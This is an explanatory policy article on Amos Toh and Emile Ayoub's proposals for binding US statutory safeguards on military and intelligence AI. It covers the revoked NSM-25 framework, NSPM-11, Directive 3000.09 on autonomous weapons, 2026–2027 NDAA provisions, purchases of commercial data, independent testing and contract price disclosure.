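# Amos Toh's proposals for binding guardrails on national security and surveillance AI

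## Amos Toh and the executive rules he wants to replace

Amos Toh is a lawyer and researcher at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. He studies how the US military and intelligence agencies buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). He objects that the executive branch writes the rules for these systems, waives them when it sees fit and checks its own compliance. He wants Congress to replace much of this system with binding law.

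Toh is senior counsel and a manager in the Brennan Center's Liberty and National Security Program. His main work on military AI is *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a report he wrote with his colleague Emile Ayoub. It traces the Pentagon's AI contracts through public procurement records, reviews the rules that govern the resulting systems and proposes changes to those rules. The Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) covers much of the same material for general readers.

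Toh came to the subject with an interest in economic power. His contributor page on Lawfare, a national security law site, lists his focus as technology's role in abuses of that power, and at Human Rights Watch he led investigations into AI's effects on public services and app-based work. Much of the report is likewise about companies: how fast the data analytics firm Palantir and the drone maker Anduril have grown on defense money, how contractors avoid certifying their prices, and how industry leaders have come to shape policy on testing products in which they have a stake. Two of the recommendations, on price disclosure and campaign finance, come directly from this interest in economic power and have little to do with civil liberties.

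Toh and Ayoub's central claim is that neither federal law nor executive policy "meaningfully addresses the risks of incorporating the technology into warfighting". They do not oppose military AI as such, and accept that it may help forecast repairs or organize supply lines and that some information about it must stay secret. They worry about what happens when a system fails or an agency misuses it. Courts almost never examine the conduct of war or covert surveillance, and Congress often lacks the information and expertise to do so. Oversight therefore depends almost entirely on the executive branch's own rules, and courts and Congress are unlikely to catch gaps in them.

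Toh and Ayoub group their recommendations by whether the White House, the Department of Defense or Congress would have to act. The recommendations form a five-part program when grouped by subject and read together with the two writers' criticisms of existing policy.

1. Congress would write AI safeguards into statute, including limits on autonomous weapons and on government purchases of personal data.
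2. Agencies would have to weigh a system's benefits and risks, with evidence, and test it under realistic conditions before relying on it.
3. Agencies would publish unclassified summaries of their most consequential systems and of the precautions they took with them.
4. Reviewers independent of the program under review, such as Congress's auditors and the Pentagon's weapons testers, would check whether agencies follow the rules.
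5. People harmed by an AI-assisted decision would have redress, meaning a way to challenge it and obtain correction or compensation.

The fifth is less developed than the rest. Toh and Ayoub criticize existing policy for not addressing redress, but their recommendations include no mechanism for providing it.

### What $75 billion covers

Toh and Ayoub estimate that AI-related program costs for autonomous systems and for surveillance and intelligence analysis "could surpass $75 billion". Their examples are an Army contract for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $22 billion; an Army agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion; about $9 billion that the Air Force plans to spend on autonomous aircraft by 2029; and $25 billion that Congress appropriated for the Golden Dome missile shield. These total $66 billion. A cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, which they list separately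 as infrastructure, would bring the sum to $75 billion.

Much of this is money the government may spend rather than money it has spent. The Palantir and headset figures are both ceilings. The contract records in the report's appendix show $71 million committed under the Palantir contract. The Army had committed $139 million under the headset contract since Anduril took it over, on top of the roughly $1.5 billion the program had cost by 2023. Golden Dome is a whole missile defense system, and AI is one component of it. But the estimate leaves out classified programs, which could be large.

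The Brennan Center tells general readers that the Department of Defense "has allocated at least some $75 billion" to AI-driven programs since 2016. The contracts do not support calling that figure a minimum, because it is a forecast based partly on contract ceilings.

The military's use of AI is better evidence of urgency than the sums it spends, which Toh and Ayoub call a modest share of a defense budget that reached $1 trillion for fiscal year 2026. It has used tools from Project Maven, a program that began in 2017 by teaching software to interpret drone footage, to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). People outside the government cannot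 count the systems in use because the military keeps its AI inventories secret, though its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023.

### Why national security AI has its own rules

Which rules apply depends on whether a system is a "national security system", a category defined in federal information security law. The category covers government computer systems used for intelligence, commanding forces, operating weapons and similar work, but not routine business applications such as payroll. The civilian rules therefore cover Pentagon software that helps pay soldiers but not Pentagon software that helps choose targets.

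President Biden kept that distinction when he began regulating the government's own use of AI. His October 2023 executive order on AI called for a separate memorandum on national security. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued rules for civilian uses in March 2024. Biden signed the national security counterpart, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. It consisted of two White House documents, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which contains the detailed rules.

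Biden's stated reasons for special treatment were the need to protect classified information, the president's authority as commander in chief to order military operations, and the agencies' differing missions. These are good reasons for an agency to keep its list of targets secret, but much weaker reasons for it to test less or demand less evidence that a system works. Toh and Ayoub find NSM-25 weaker than the civilian rules in several respects and argue that it should have followed them more closely.

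### How NSM-25 worked

NSM-25 sorted uses of AI by risk and began with nine prohibitions. For instance, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to make the final decision on an asylum claim, or to remove human involvement from actions critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons.

The nuclear ban had no exception, but several of the others were narrower than they looked. Two barred agencies from "unlawfully" suppressing free speech and from "unlawfully" disadvantaging people because of race, religion and other traits, which the law already forbade. Another barred agencies from using AI to infer a person's emotional state, except for a "lawful and justified reason" such as supporting the health of consenting government personnel. Toh and Ayoub object that this exception could stretch to combat operations, even though critics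 call emotion inference unreliable and pseudoscientific. The mention of consenting personnel suggests that the drafters had milder uses in mind, but it was only an example, and the agency that wanted the technology would also decide whether its reason was justified.

The next category was high-impact uses, which agencies could adopt with extra safeguards. It covered AI whose output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to civil liberties, privacy, safety or national security, among other things. Classifying someone as a terrorist threat was presumed to be high-impact if the label could affect the person's liberty, job or immigration status. So was tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Toh and Ayoub read NSM-25 as seemingly applying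 to software that identified targets, with the directive applying instead once the military used the same software to strike them.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to complete a written impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality. The assessment was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The agency also had to test the system in a realistic context, look for factors that could produce unlawful discrimination, train the operators, counter their tendency to defer to the system, and keep monitoring it during use.

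These requirements were demanding on paper, but agencies were largely left to enforce them on themselves. NSM-25 called for an evaluation by someone who had not helped develop the system, "to the extent practicable". That evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer, who could also waive the safeguards. Each agency had to keep an annual inventory of its high-impact systems and their purposes, and report it to the agency's head and the president's national security adviser. No rule required the agency to send the inventory to Congress or make its contents public. An injured person could not sue for a breach because the framework disclaimed any right enforceable in court.

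Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to begin following these practices. By then Donald Trump was three months into his second term and had revoked the executive order that led to NSM-25. The safeguards were due to apply for a little over thirteen months, all under an administration that had not chosen them, so there is very little record of how well they worked.

### What NSPM-11 changed

Toh and Ayoub published their report in March 2026, while the Trump administration was still reviewing NSM-25, and advised the White House to close the memorandum's loopholes. Trump revoked NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and lists no sections that survive. The prohibited uses, the high-impact category, the safeguards and the inventory requirement all lost force as presidential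 policy.

The status of the policies that individual departments wrote to carry out NSM-25 is less clear. "Associated guidance" might include them. But Trump told agencies to update their existing policies after new guidance comes out, which suggests that some of them remain in place until then.

The replacement, NSPM-11, consists mostly of goals and deadlines. It has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance that systems are reliable and controllable, and accountability through the chain of command. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Like some of Biden's prohibitions, the ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. NSPM-11 keeps a general testing requirement, with the stated purposes of security, reliability and interoperability, and gave defense and intelligence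 officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It does not instruct agencies to weigh a system's benefits against its risks to the people it affects.

Some of this may come back. Trump gave the OMB director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for such systems, 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a new governance policy with reporting requirements. The policy is supposed to match the civilian AI rules as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate", which is close to what Toh and Ayoub wanted from the White House. But executive officials would again decide how much protection is appropriate, and the next president could again cancel the policy, which is a problem from Toh and Ayoub's point of view.

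NSPM-11 is far more specific about contracts. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, a requirement that also covers subcontractors. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to one year and must report each to the White House in writing within 30 days. These terms came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its model. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in a client alert, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), that all four pillars would likely become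 contract requirements.

Toh and Ayoub also want the government to bargain harder with its suppliers, but for a different purpose. They want the Department of Defense to negotiate rights to the data it needs to audit commercial systems and monitor their risks. A clause that stops a vendor from switching off a system does not help the department see how that system reaches its conclusions.

Speed is a more plausible reason for discarding NSM-25 entirely than the reasons the White House gave. Assessments and realistic tests take time, and Trump wanted national security staff to have the newest models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The White House claimed that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates", which the fact sheet does not identify, and fostered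 dependence on single vendors. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the text of NSM-25, in which Biden ordered officials to recommend procurement changes that would give the government a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive.

Toh does not appear to have published a response to NSPM-11. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), released eleven days after Trump signed NSPM-11, analyzes a different order from the same month, on voluntary government testing of advanced commercial models for cybersecurity risks. It argues that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority, and does not discuss NSPM-11. Because NSM-25 has been revoked, the White House can no longer amend it as Toh and Ayoub advised. Congress can still follow their advice to codify and improve on its safeguards, and the memorandum's cancellation after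 nineteen months is a better argument for a statute than any they had in March.

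## Limits written into law

Toh argues for legislation mainly because it is harder to undo than a presidential memorandum. Trump needed only his signature to cancel NSM-25. If Congress had enacted the same safeguards, he would have needed both chambers to repeal them, and agencies would have had to keep following them until then.

Congress can also decide who grants exceptions. Under NSM-25, an agency's own chief AI officer could waive the safeguards. A statute could give that decision to someone outside the agency, or require the agency to report each waiver to Congress.

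But lawmakers can write vague rules and generous waivers as easily as a president can. If they require an agency's AI to be "safe" but let the agency define the term, the agency is about as free as before. Laws are also slow to change. Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, favors congressional oversight of AI in targeting, but he warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that restrictions will be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves.

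### What Congress enacted for 2026

Congress began writing limits on national security AI into law in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, for fiscal year 2026. Toh (2025) reviewed the bill shortly before it passed, in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. He welcomed it because it established that Congress shares responsibility with the president for setting rules on national security AI, but he was less impressed by the rules themselves.

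Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the AI they buy or build against eight criteria, including efficacy, safety, fairness and lawfulness. Section 6603 requires similar testing standards when agencies use widely available models such as ChatGPT. Toh called this framework "threadbare" compared with NSM-25, which named specific risks, such as unlawful discrimination, and specific ways to reduce them.

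An intelligence agency might use a language model to search Arabic social media posts for threats. Toh notes that such models can misread context, especially outside English. The agency has to track the model's efficacy and fairness, but those criteria include no acceptable error rate or threshold for ending the model's use. Whether the evaluation protects anyone depends on how the agency defines "efficacy" and "fairness".

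Sections 6602 and 6603 stayed in force when Trump revoked NSM-25 six months later. Intelligence agencies must still evaluate their AI in general terms, but the detailed rules are gone. This is good evidence for Toh's argument about durability and for his complaint that Congress had put too little into the law.

The act's provisions for the Department of Defense are similarly uneven. Section 1513 requires a framework for security risks such as the theft of training data or tampering with it. Toh objects that the section doesn't cover the risk of agencies or adversaries reconstructing personal data from a trained model. The act also requires a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

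Section 1654 shows that Congress can write a hard limit into law. It bars the secretary of defense from buying missile interception as a subscription service, and it reserves decisions about targeting and launch for federal employees and the armed forces. These terms are specific enough that officials can follow them without having to interpret a word like "fairness". But the ban covers only missile defense. Toh points out that the Army still licenses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which it uses to analyze surveillance data and choose targets.

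### What is left to codify

Toh and Ayoub want Congress to "codify and improve on" NSM-25's risk management framework. In March 2026, such a law would have given legal force to duties agencies already had. The president deliberately removed those duties in June, so Congress would now have to restore them, and he could veto the bill. The text of NSM-25 is still public, so Congress can copy its impact assessments, testing rules and list of high-impact uses, but it has little experience with them to draw on.

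The two writers offer Sen. Peter Welch's *Artificial Intelligence Weapon Accountability and Risk Evaluation Act of 2024*, or AWARE Act, as a starting point. The bill would require the Department of Defense to keep a list of all its AI-enabled weapons, targeting systems and the decision software that supports them. The department would assess each use on seven criteria, including reliability, privacy, risk of civilian harm and any tendency to escalate a conflict. It would repeat the assessment every year and after each update to the underlying model. Each year, it would send Congress the list and a report on the findings, and release the unclassified part to the public.

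Unlike NSM-25, the AWARE Act would guarantee that Congress sees the inventory. In other respects it is weaker than the policy it is supposed to help replace. It bans nothing, and it would let the department field a system before assessing it and keep using it after a bad result. The ledger and the assessment process would not be due until three years after enactment. The bill would not cover software that labels people as terrorist threats unless the software supported a weapon or targeting system, although NSM-25 presumed many such uses to be high-impact.

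The bill also expired at the end of the Congress in which Welch introduced it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct in its entry *AWARE Act of 2024*.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is a better model. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on June 2, three months after Toh and Ayoub's report and three days before Trump revoked NSM-25. It covers "high-consequence" applications, including AI that recommends targets and AI that analyzes people inside the United States. Before the military used one in operations, an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to determine in writing that it met requirements including realistic testing, legal review, record-keeping and a way for operators to override the system. The Armed Services committees would normally get 15 days'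 notice, but in extraordinary circumstances they could be notified within 48 hours after first use.

The bill omits some of what Toh and Ayoub want. It does not require the Department of Defense to show that a system's benefits outweigh its risks, and the notice goes to Congress but not to the public. The approving official would apply the requirements "as appropriate to the application", which leaves room for both judgment and evasion. The bill applies only to the Department of Defense, so it would not bind the CIA or the FBI.

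### Surveillance law and purchased data

Toh and Ayoub also want Congress to examine how to adapt the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on intelligence surveillance, to the training and use of AI. Section 702 of FISA shows why, because it lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including messages Americans send them. Agencies can keep the messages for up to five years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026).

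If an agency trains a model on those messages and deletes them when the five years are up, the model may still reproduce some of their contents. NSM-25 left agencies to decide how limits on Americans' information applied to training. Toh and Ayoub identify this gap but do not say what an amended FISA should provide.

Toh's proposals are much more specific about commercially available information, meaning personal data that agencies buy from brokers instead of obtaining with a court order. In an invented but realistic case, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought smartphone location data before, buys a year of records for every phone seen near a naval base to find spies. The records contain no names, but AI can work out where each phone is at night and during the workday, which is often enough to identify the owner. It can then link phones that travel together and give each owner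 a suspicion score.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence recognizes in its policy framework that buying information puts privacy at risk, but the framework does not prohibit agencies from buying information that the Constitution or a statute would otherwise protect. Officials at the agency would apply discretionary standards, conclude that the purchase met them and go ahead without needing a judge's approval. Toh and Ayoub fear that this will become a "box-checking exercise".

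The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which they endorse, would bar agencies from buying personal information protected by the Constitution or by statute. Phone location records are a strong candidate for protection because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand them over. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that no court has decided whether the same reasoning applies when the government buys the records, and agencies have taken advantage of this uncertainty. An agency that could not buy the records would have to seek a warrant in court and would struggle to get one. A warrant requires evidence tied to a particular suspect or place, and the agency buys everyone's records because it has no suspect.

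A newer bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act of March 2026, would require law enforcement to get a warrant for location data, regardless of how it obtains the data. It would also require a warrant before agencies read Americans' communications collected under section 702, with exceptions for emergencies. The foundation, which supports the bill, concedes that companies could still volunteer other kinds of data without a warrant.

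A ban on purchases controls what an agency acquires but not, by itself, how AI analyzes data the agency already holds. It would also do little for foreigners. Toh and Ayoub describe a US intelligence program called SKYNET that analyzed phone metadata collected in Pakistan and misidentified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he regularly traveled for work to areas with known terrorist activity. The government put him on a watch list, and none of these purchase rules would have helped him.

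Gillibrand's bill directly restricts analysis, but only of Americans and only by the Department of Defense. The department could not use AI to track an American inside the country, map that person's routines or assign them a threat score. In the naval base example, the bill would stop the general search but still allow AI for counterintelligence against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat", so the agency could act on a tip about a particular person. A separate clause on purchased data is much weaker because it applies only when the "primary purpose" is to get around legal protections, and an agency can nearly always cite another purpose.

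The comprehensive consumer privacy law that Toh and Ayoub want would limit the supply of personal data. If companies collected and sold less of it, US agencies and foreign governments would have less to buy. The law is also the broadest of the three proposals, since it would regulate much of the private economy to solve a problem that is partly about government.

Congress had not closed the gap by the summer of 2026. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed in March that the bureau buys Americans' data for law enforcement. In July, Faiza Patel (2026) warned in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gave it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

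### Directive 3000.09

The rules for autonomous weapons are older than those for other military AI, but they too are executive policy. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own after someone switches it on. A drone that finds and fires on military installations by itself would qualify, while one that waits for an operator to confirm the target is semiautonomous.

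The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review them twice. Before development, the officials must check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before the military fields the weapon, they must verify that it can be used in line with the laws of war. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, reads "appropriate levels" as requiring human involvement in broader decisions about how, when and where to employ the weapon, but not human approval of each shot.

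The directive does not require review for systems that apply nonlethal, nonkinetic force to equipment, such as a directed-energy weapon that disables enemy electronics. Officials can also waive the review for "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. In 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether this was still true. There is little evidence that the safeguard works, because nobody had used it in the seven years before the 2019 disclosure. This may be only because the military had not tried to build the kinds of weapons that require review.

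Toh and Ayoub also criticize changes in the 2023 revision. The old directive required testing to "ensure" that systems kept failures to a minimum, while the new one requires only "sufficient confidence". The definition of an unintended engagement used to cover force that damaged people or objects other than the target. It now covers force used *against* them, which human rights experts fear could exclude bystanders hurt in a strike on the right target. The department said it meant to clarify the definition, not narrow it.

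Toh and Ayoub's recommendations are narrower than these criticisms. They want Congress to investigate how the department uses autonomous and semiautonomous weapons, specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, and prohibit types of systems that cannot meet that standard. Exceptions for urgent need would have a time limit and apply only in real emergencies, such as when waiting for a review would put troops in imminent danger. Congress would also consider extending the review to some semiautonomous weapons. Toh and Ayoub do not specify which weapons would be lawful and which prohibited, although that is the hardest part of the task.

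Section 1061 of the 2026 NDAA addresses a small part of this. When the department waives the directive, it must send the defense committees in Congress a report that explains which weapons the waiver covers, why officials granted it and how long they expect it to last. Toh called this a "small but critical step" but noted that it does not restrict the waivers. The reports also won't cover weapons that never needed a waiver because officials classified them as semiautonomous or exempt.

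The directive has a bigger gap for software that recommends targets but does not fire. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn statement about the war with Iran by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. According to the statement, a version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in the Maven Smart System that sent more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. NSM-25 seems to have applied to such software, so revoking it left target selection with even fewer AI-specific rules than autonomous weapons have.

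### The 2027 bills

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to the list of prohibited weapons that Toh and Ayoub asked for. It would ban autonomous weapons except in a few categories, mainly the defense of bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. Under that main exception, the weapon could select only military objects, never people. The department could field an autonomous weapon outside those categories only if Congress passed a resolution naming that weapon, and the permission would expire after three years.

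The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a more flexible approach in its version of the 2027 NDAA. Its provisions largely follow a bill by Sens. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Section 1647 covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", meaning they can "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force, ensure that it is lawful and understand the context in which the weapon operates. The department would sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need.

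This is more definite than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it would legally require review before development and before fielding. But because of the word "or", a weapon could apparently choose and attack a target without anyone's approval, as long as someone could stop it. Toh and Ayoub had argued for a minimum of human oversight between identifying a target and firing, so that an operator could correct a mistake. Being able to interrupt an attack helps only if the operator notices the mistake in time. A House bill from July, first reported in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), is stricter and would have a human make the final decision to use lethal force.

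The committee also adopted three prohibitions from a bill by Sen. Elissa Slotkin. They cover using AI to launch nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Slotkin's bill would have let the secretary of defense waive the last prohibition in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than a trained human, but Just Security notes that the committee removed the waiver.

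This does not clearly go beyond what Toh and Ayoub requested, even though they would keep an emergency exception. Their exception, for "urgent military need," lets the department skip a review, whereas Slotkin's waiver would have let it use a weapon that failed the standard. A ban on force without "appropriate" judgment is also only as firm as the definition of that word, because a secretary who can decide that light supervision is appropriate for a particular weapon does not need a waiver.

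The domestic surveillance ban may have more effect. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, Slotkin's version requires an "individualized, articulable legal basis" for monitoring people in the United States. The Defense Intelligence Agency would have no such basis to monitor most of the phone owners near the naval base.

The House was less prescriptive. Section 1524 of its NDAA would order the department to revise Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI that supports planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". The revised directive would have to cover human responsibility, testing, audits and human intervention, but the department would write most of the requirements it has to follow. Section 1653 of the Senate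 committee's version also leaves the details to the department. It would require the secretary to issue regulations that keep an accountable human chain of command over every use of force.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June (Breaking Defense, 2026). A July 14 vote to take it up in the full Senate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version by four votes on July 22. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the House also attached an unrelated voter eligibility bill, which gives senators another reason to object.

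*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in mid-October, and the chambers do not appear to have published a compromise since. Negotiators could keep the Senate's bans, settle for the House's order to revise the directive, or drop both. If they reach no agreement before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills expire.

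## Assessment, disclosure, oversight and redress

Suppose a military intelligence agency buys software to find terrorists. The software combines phone records, travel histories and social media posts, and scores each person by how likely they are to belong to a terrorist group. Analysts review the highest scores and decide whom to put on a watch list. This fictional system resembles SKYNET, the American program that wrongly flagged a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda, and Lavender, a tool the Israeli military reportedly uses to score people in Gaza.

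Under NSM-25, the software would probably have counted as a high-impact use, since someone placed on a watch list can lose a job or a visa. Directive 3000.09 would not cover it because the directive leaves out systems that only analyze intelligence or recommend targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The Trump administration does not appear to have published the governance policy due by September 3, 2026. The White House also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, so the agency may be following new rules the public cannot read.

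### Assessment and testing

Under NSM-25, the agency had to write an impact assessment before using the software, but it did not have to back its claims with evidence. The civilian rules required "specific metrics and qualitative analysis", and Toh and Ayoub want the same requirement for national security systems. Otherwise, they argue, the military could field unproven technology without rigorously justifying its use.

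When software searches a large population for a few people, most of those it flags can be innocent even if its error rate is low. Suppose the agency scans the records of one million people, 100 of whom are terrorists. The software flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the software is right about 99 percent of people. But 1 percent of everyone else is about 10,000 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is a terrorist. An agency that had to report this figure would find it hard to argue that a high score is good evidence against anyone. An agency that could choose its own metric might report the 99 percent instead. Toh and Ayoub do not specify which metrics an agency should use or how many errors are too many.

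The agency could also avoid the work by getting a waiver. Its chief AI officer could grant one if a safeguard would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or "increase risks to privacy, civil liberties, or safety" (Liang 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). Toh and Ayoub find it unclear how a safeguard meant to reduce risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety could increase them. It could do so in at least one way, because an agency testing whether the software flags Muslims too often may have to find out who is Muslim. The exception for agency operations is harder to defend, because almost any agency under time pressure could claim it. Each waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it indefinitely.

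Toh and Ayoub would allow waivers only for specific and serious national security concerns, for at most one year, and with a concrete plan for bringing the system into compliance. The agency might get a waiver to use the software right after an attack, but not merely because testing was inconvenient. The plan is the most useful addition, since it commits the agency to testing eventually. But they do not say who should approve waivers or whether an agency could apply again after a year. If the chief AI officer still decides and can approve a second application, the new rule could work much like the old one.

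Early results from Project Maven show why they also want realistic tests. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in snow. Soldiers were correct 84 percent of the time. In a 2021 Air Force test, a different system detected only 25 percent of missile threats because the footage came from an unfamiliar angle. These results are old and a poor guide to current models' accuracy, but they are still good evidence that software can do well on familiar data and fail in the field.

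Threat-scoring software is harder to test than a tank detector. Testers can park a tank in a snowy field and see whether the detector finds it, but they often cannot establish whether a man with a high threat score is a terrorist. If nobody ever charges or clears him, the agency may count his score as a success. Toh's recommendations do not address this problem, which would remain even with plenty of time and money for testing.

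It may have neither. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees testing of major weapons systems, was responsible for 268 of them as of March 2026, some with extensive AI. By then Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved its staff and ended all its contractor support. The remaining staff have less time to check whether the armed services and their vendors tested each system properly and fixed the problems they found. Toh and Ayoub want to expand the office instead, extend its testing to more AI programs, and preserve its independence and annual public reports. This would help with the watch-list software only if the expansion covered intelligence analysis as well as weapons. It would not help if the CIA ran the software, because DOT&E is part of the Department of Defense.

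The department has few testers of its own, so it has to trust its suppliers. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, began asking vendors to fill in worksheets on topics such as how they evaluated their models' performance and prevented manipulation. The unit's own review in 2022 found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details about how their algorithms worked. It also found that the department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to assess compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

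There is little sign that the department has become less dependent in the four years since that finding. The unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website in 2025. The department has hired Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing military uses of such models. Industry leaders have urged the department to let "more mature vendors" certify their own testing.

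Toh and Ayoub want the department to negotiate data rights that would let it check a vendor's claims for itself. The 2026 NDAA directs intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms on data rights, though Toh notes that it does not require agencies to use them.

Analysts can also undo the benefits of good testing if they trust the scores too much. NSM-25 required training to counter this, but Israel's experience suggests that training may not be enough in wartime. Media investigations found that some analysts checked Lavender's recommendations against one piece of human intelligence instead of the usual two, and that others accepted them without any corroboration. The Israeli military says its analysts verify the output of such tools.

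### Public disclosure

Neither Congress nor the public had a right to see the NSM-25 inventory that would have listed the software. AI oversight officials had to write annual reports on their work. Agencies had to publish these only to the "greatest extent practicable", so an agency could decide not to publish its failures.

Toh and Ayoub would require unclassified summaries of high-impact systems, with links to procurement records and an account of how the agency carried out the safeguards. They concede that some information must stay secret, including details that would reveal intelligence sources and methods. If the agency announced that frequent changes of phone number raise a person's score, terrorists would keep their old numbers. But it would give them little help by naming the company that built the software, describing the software's general purpose and reporting whether it had passed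 its tests.

An agency might reply that the software's existence is secret, and sometimes this will be true. But the agency would be judging its own system, and the proposal doesn't have anyone outside the agency check that judgment. The most sensitive systems would be the easiest to leave out, and they may also be the most dangerous to the people they flag.

Toh and Ayoub call the wider problem a "triple black box". The legal scholar Ashley Deeks had already described a double black box, in which agencies that work in secret use AI whose reasoning is hard to explain. Commercial secrecy is the third layer. With the watch-list software, an analyst may not know why someone got a high score, the public may not know that the agency uses scores, and the agency may have no right to inspect how the vendor built the model. The Freedom of Information Act does not solve this because it has broad exemptions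 for trade secrets and commercial information.

The links to procurement records would provide limited information. Public databases record basic transactions but contain little about a contract's purpose or progress, or about whether the vendor delivered a working product. They leave out classified contracts and do not consistently identify the original developer when an agency buys through a reseller. Between 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon also removed contracts for drone and satellite surveillance and for an intelligence-sharing system from these databases.

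The department's records are even harder to follow for prototypes, because it prefers to buy them through "other transaction" agreements. These agreements are exempt from many ordinary contracting rules, and about half go to groups of companies that bid together. The records sometimes don't show which companies belong to a group or how they divided the money.

### Contract prices

The government can also lack information about what it is buying. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires some contractors to disclose their cost and pricing data and certify that it is "accurate, complete and current". The requirement applies to contracts above a certain value when there is too little competition to keep the price down. If the data turns out to be wrong, the government can have the price adjusted.

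Say the agency pays $5 million for the watch-list software, and only one company makes it. Before the 2026 NDAA, the threshold was $2 million, so the company would ordinarily have had to certify its data. Congress raised the threshold to $10 million, so the company no longer has to. Toh and Ayoub would lower the threshold to $750,000, which would cover the contract again and make it harder to avoid the rule by splitting up a purchase. The spare parts supplier TransDigm avoided certification on 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019, which let it make $20.8 million in excess profits.

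But the company might not have to certify anything even with a threshold of $750,000. Commercial products are exempt, and since the 1990s these have included military technology that is merely "of a type" used by the public. The department has applied the exemption to licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System. Other transaction agreements are also exempt. The 2026 NDAA added an exemption for "nontraditional" defense contractors, which Toh expects to include many technology firms. He and Ayoub would narrow the commercial exemption, but they do not specifically recommend repealing the one for nontraditional contractors, so their lower threshold might not affect software made by a start-up.

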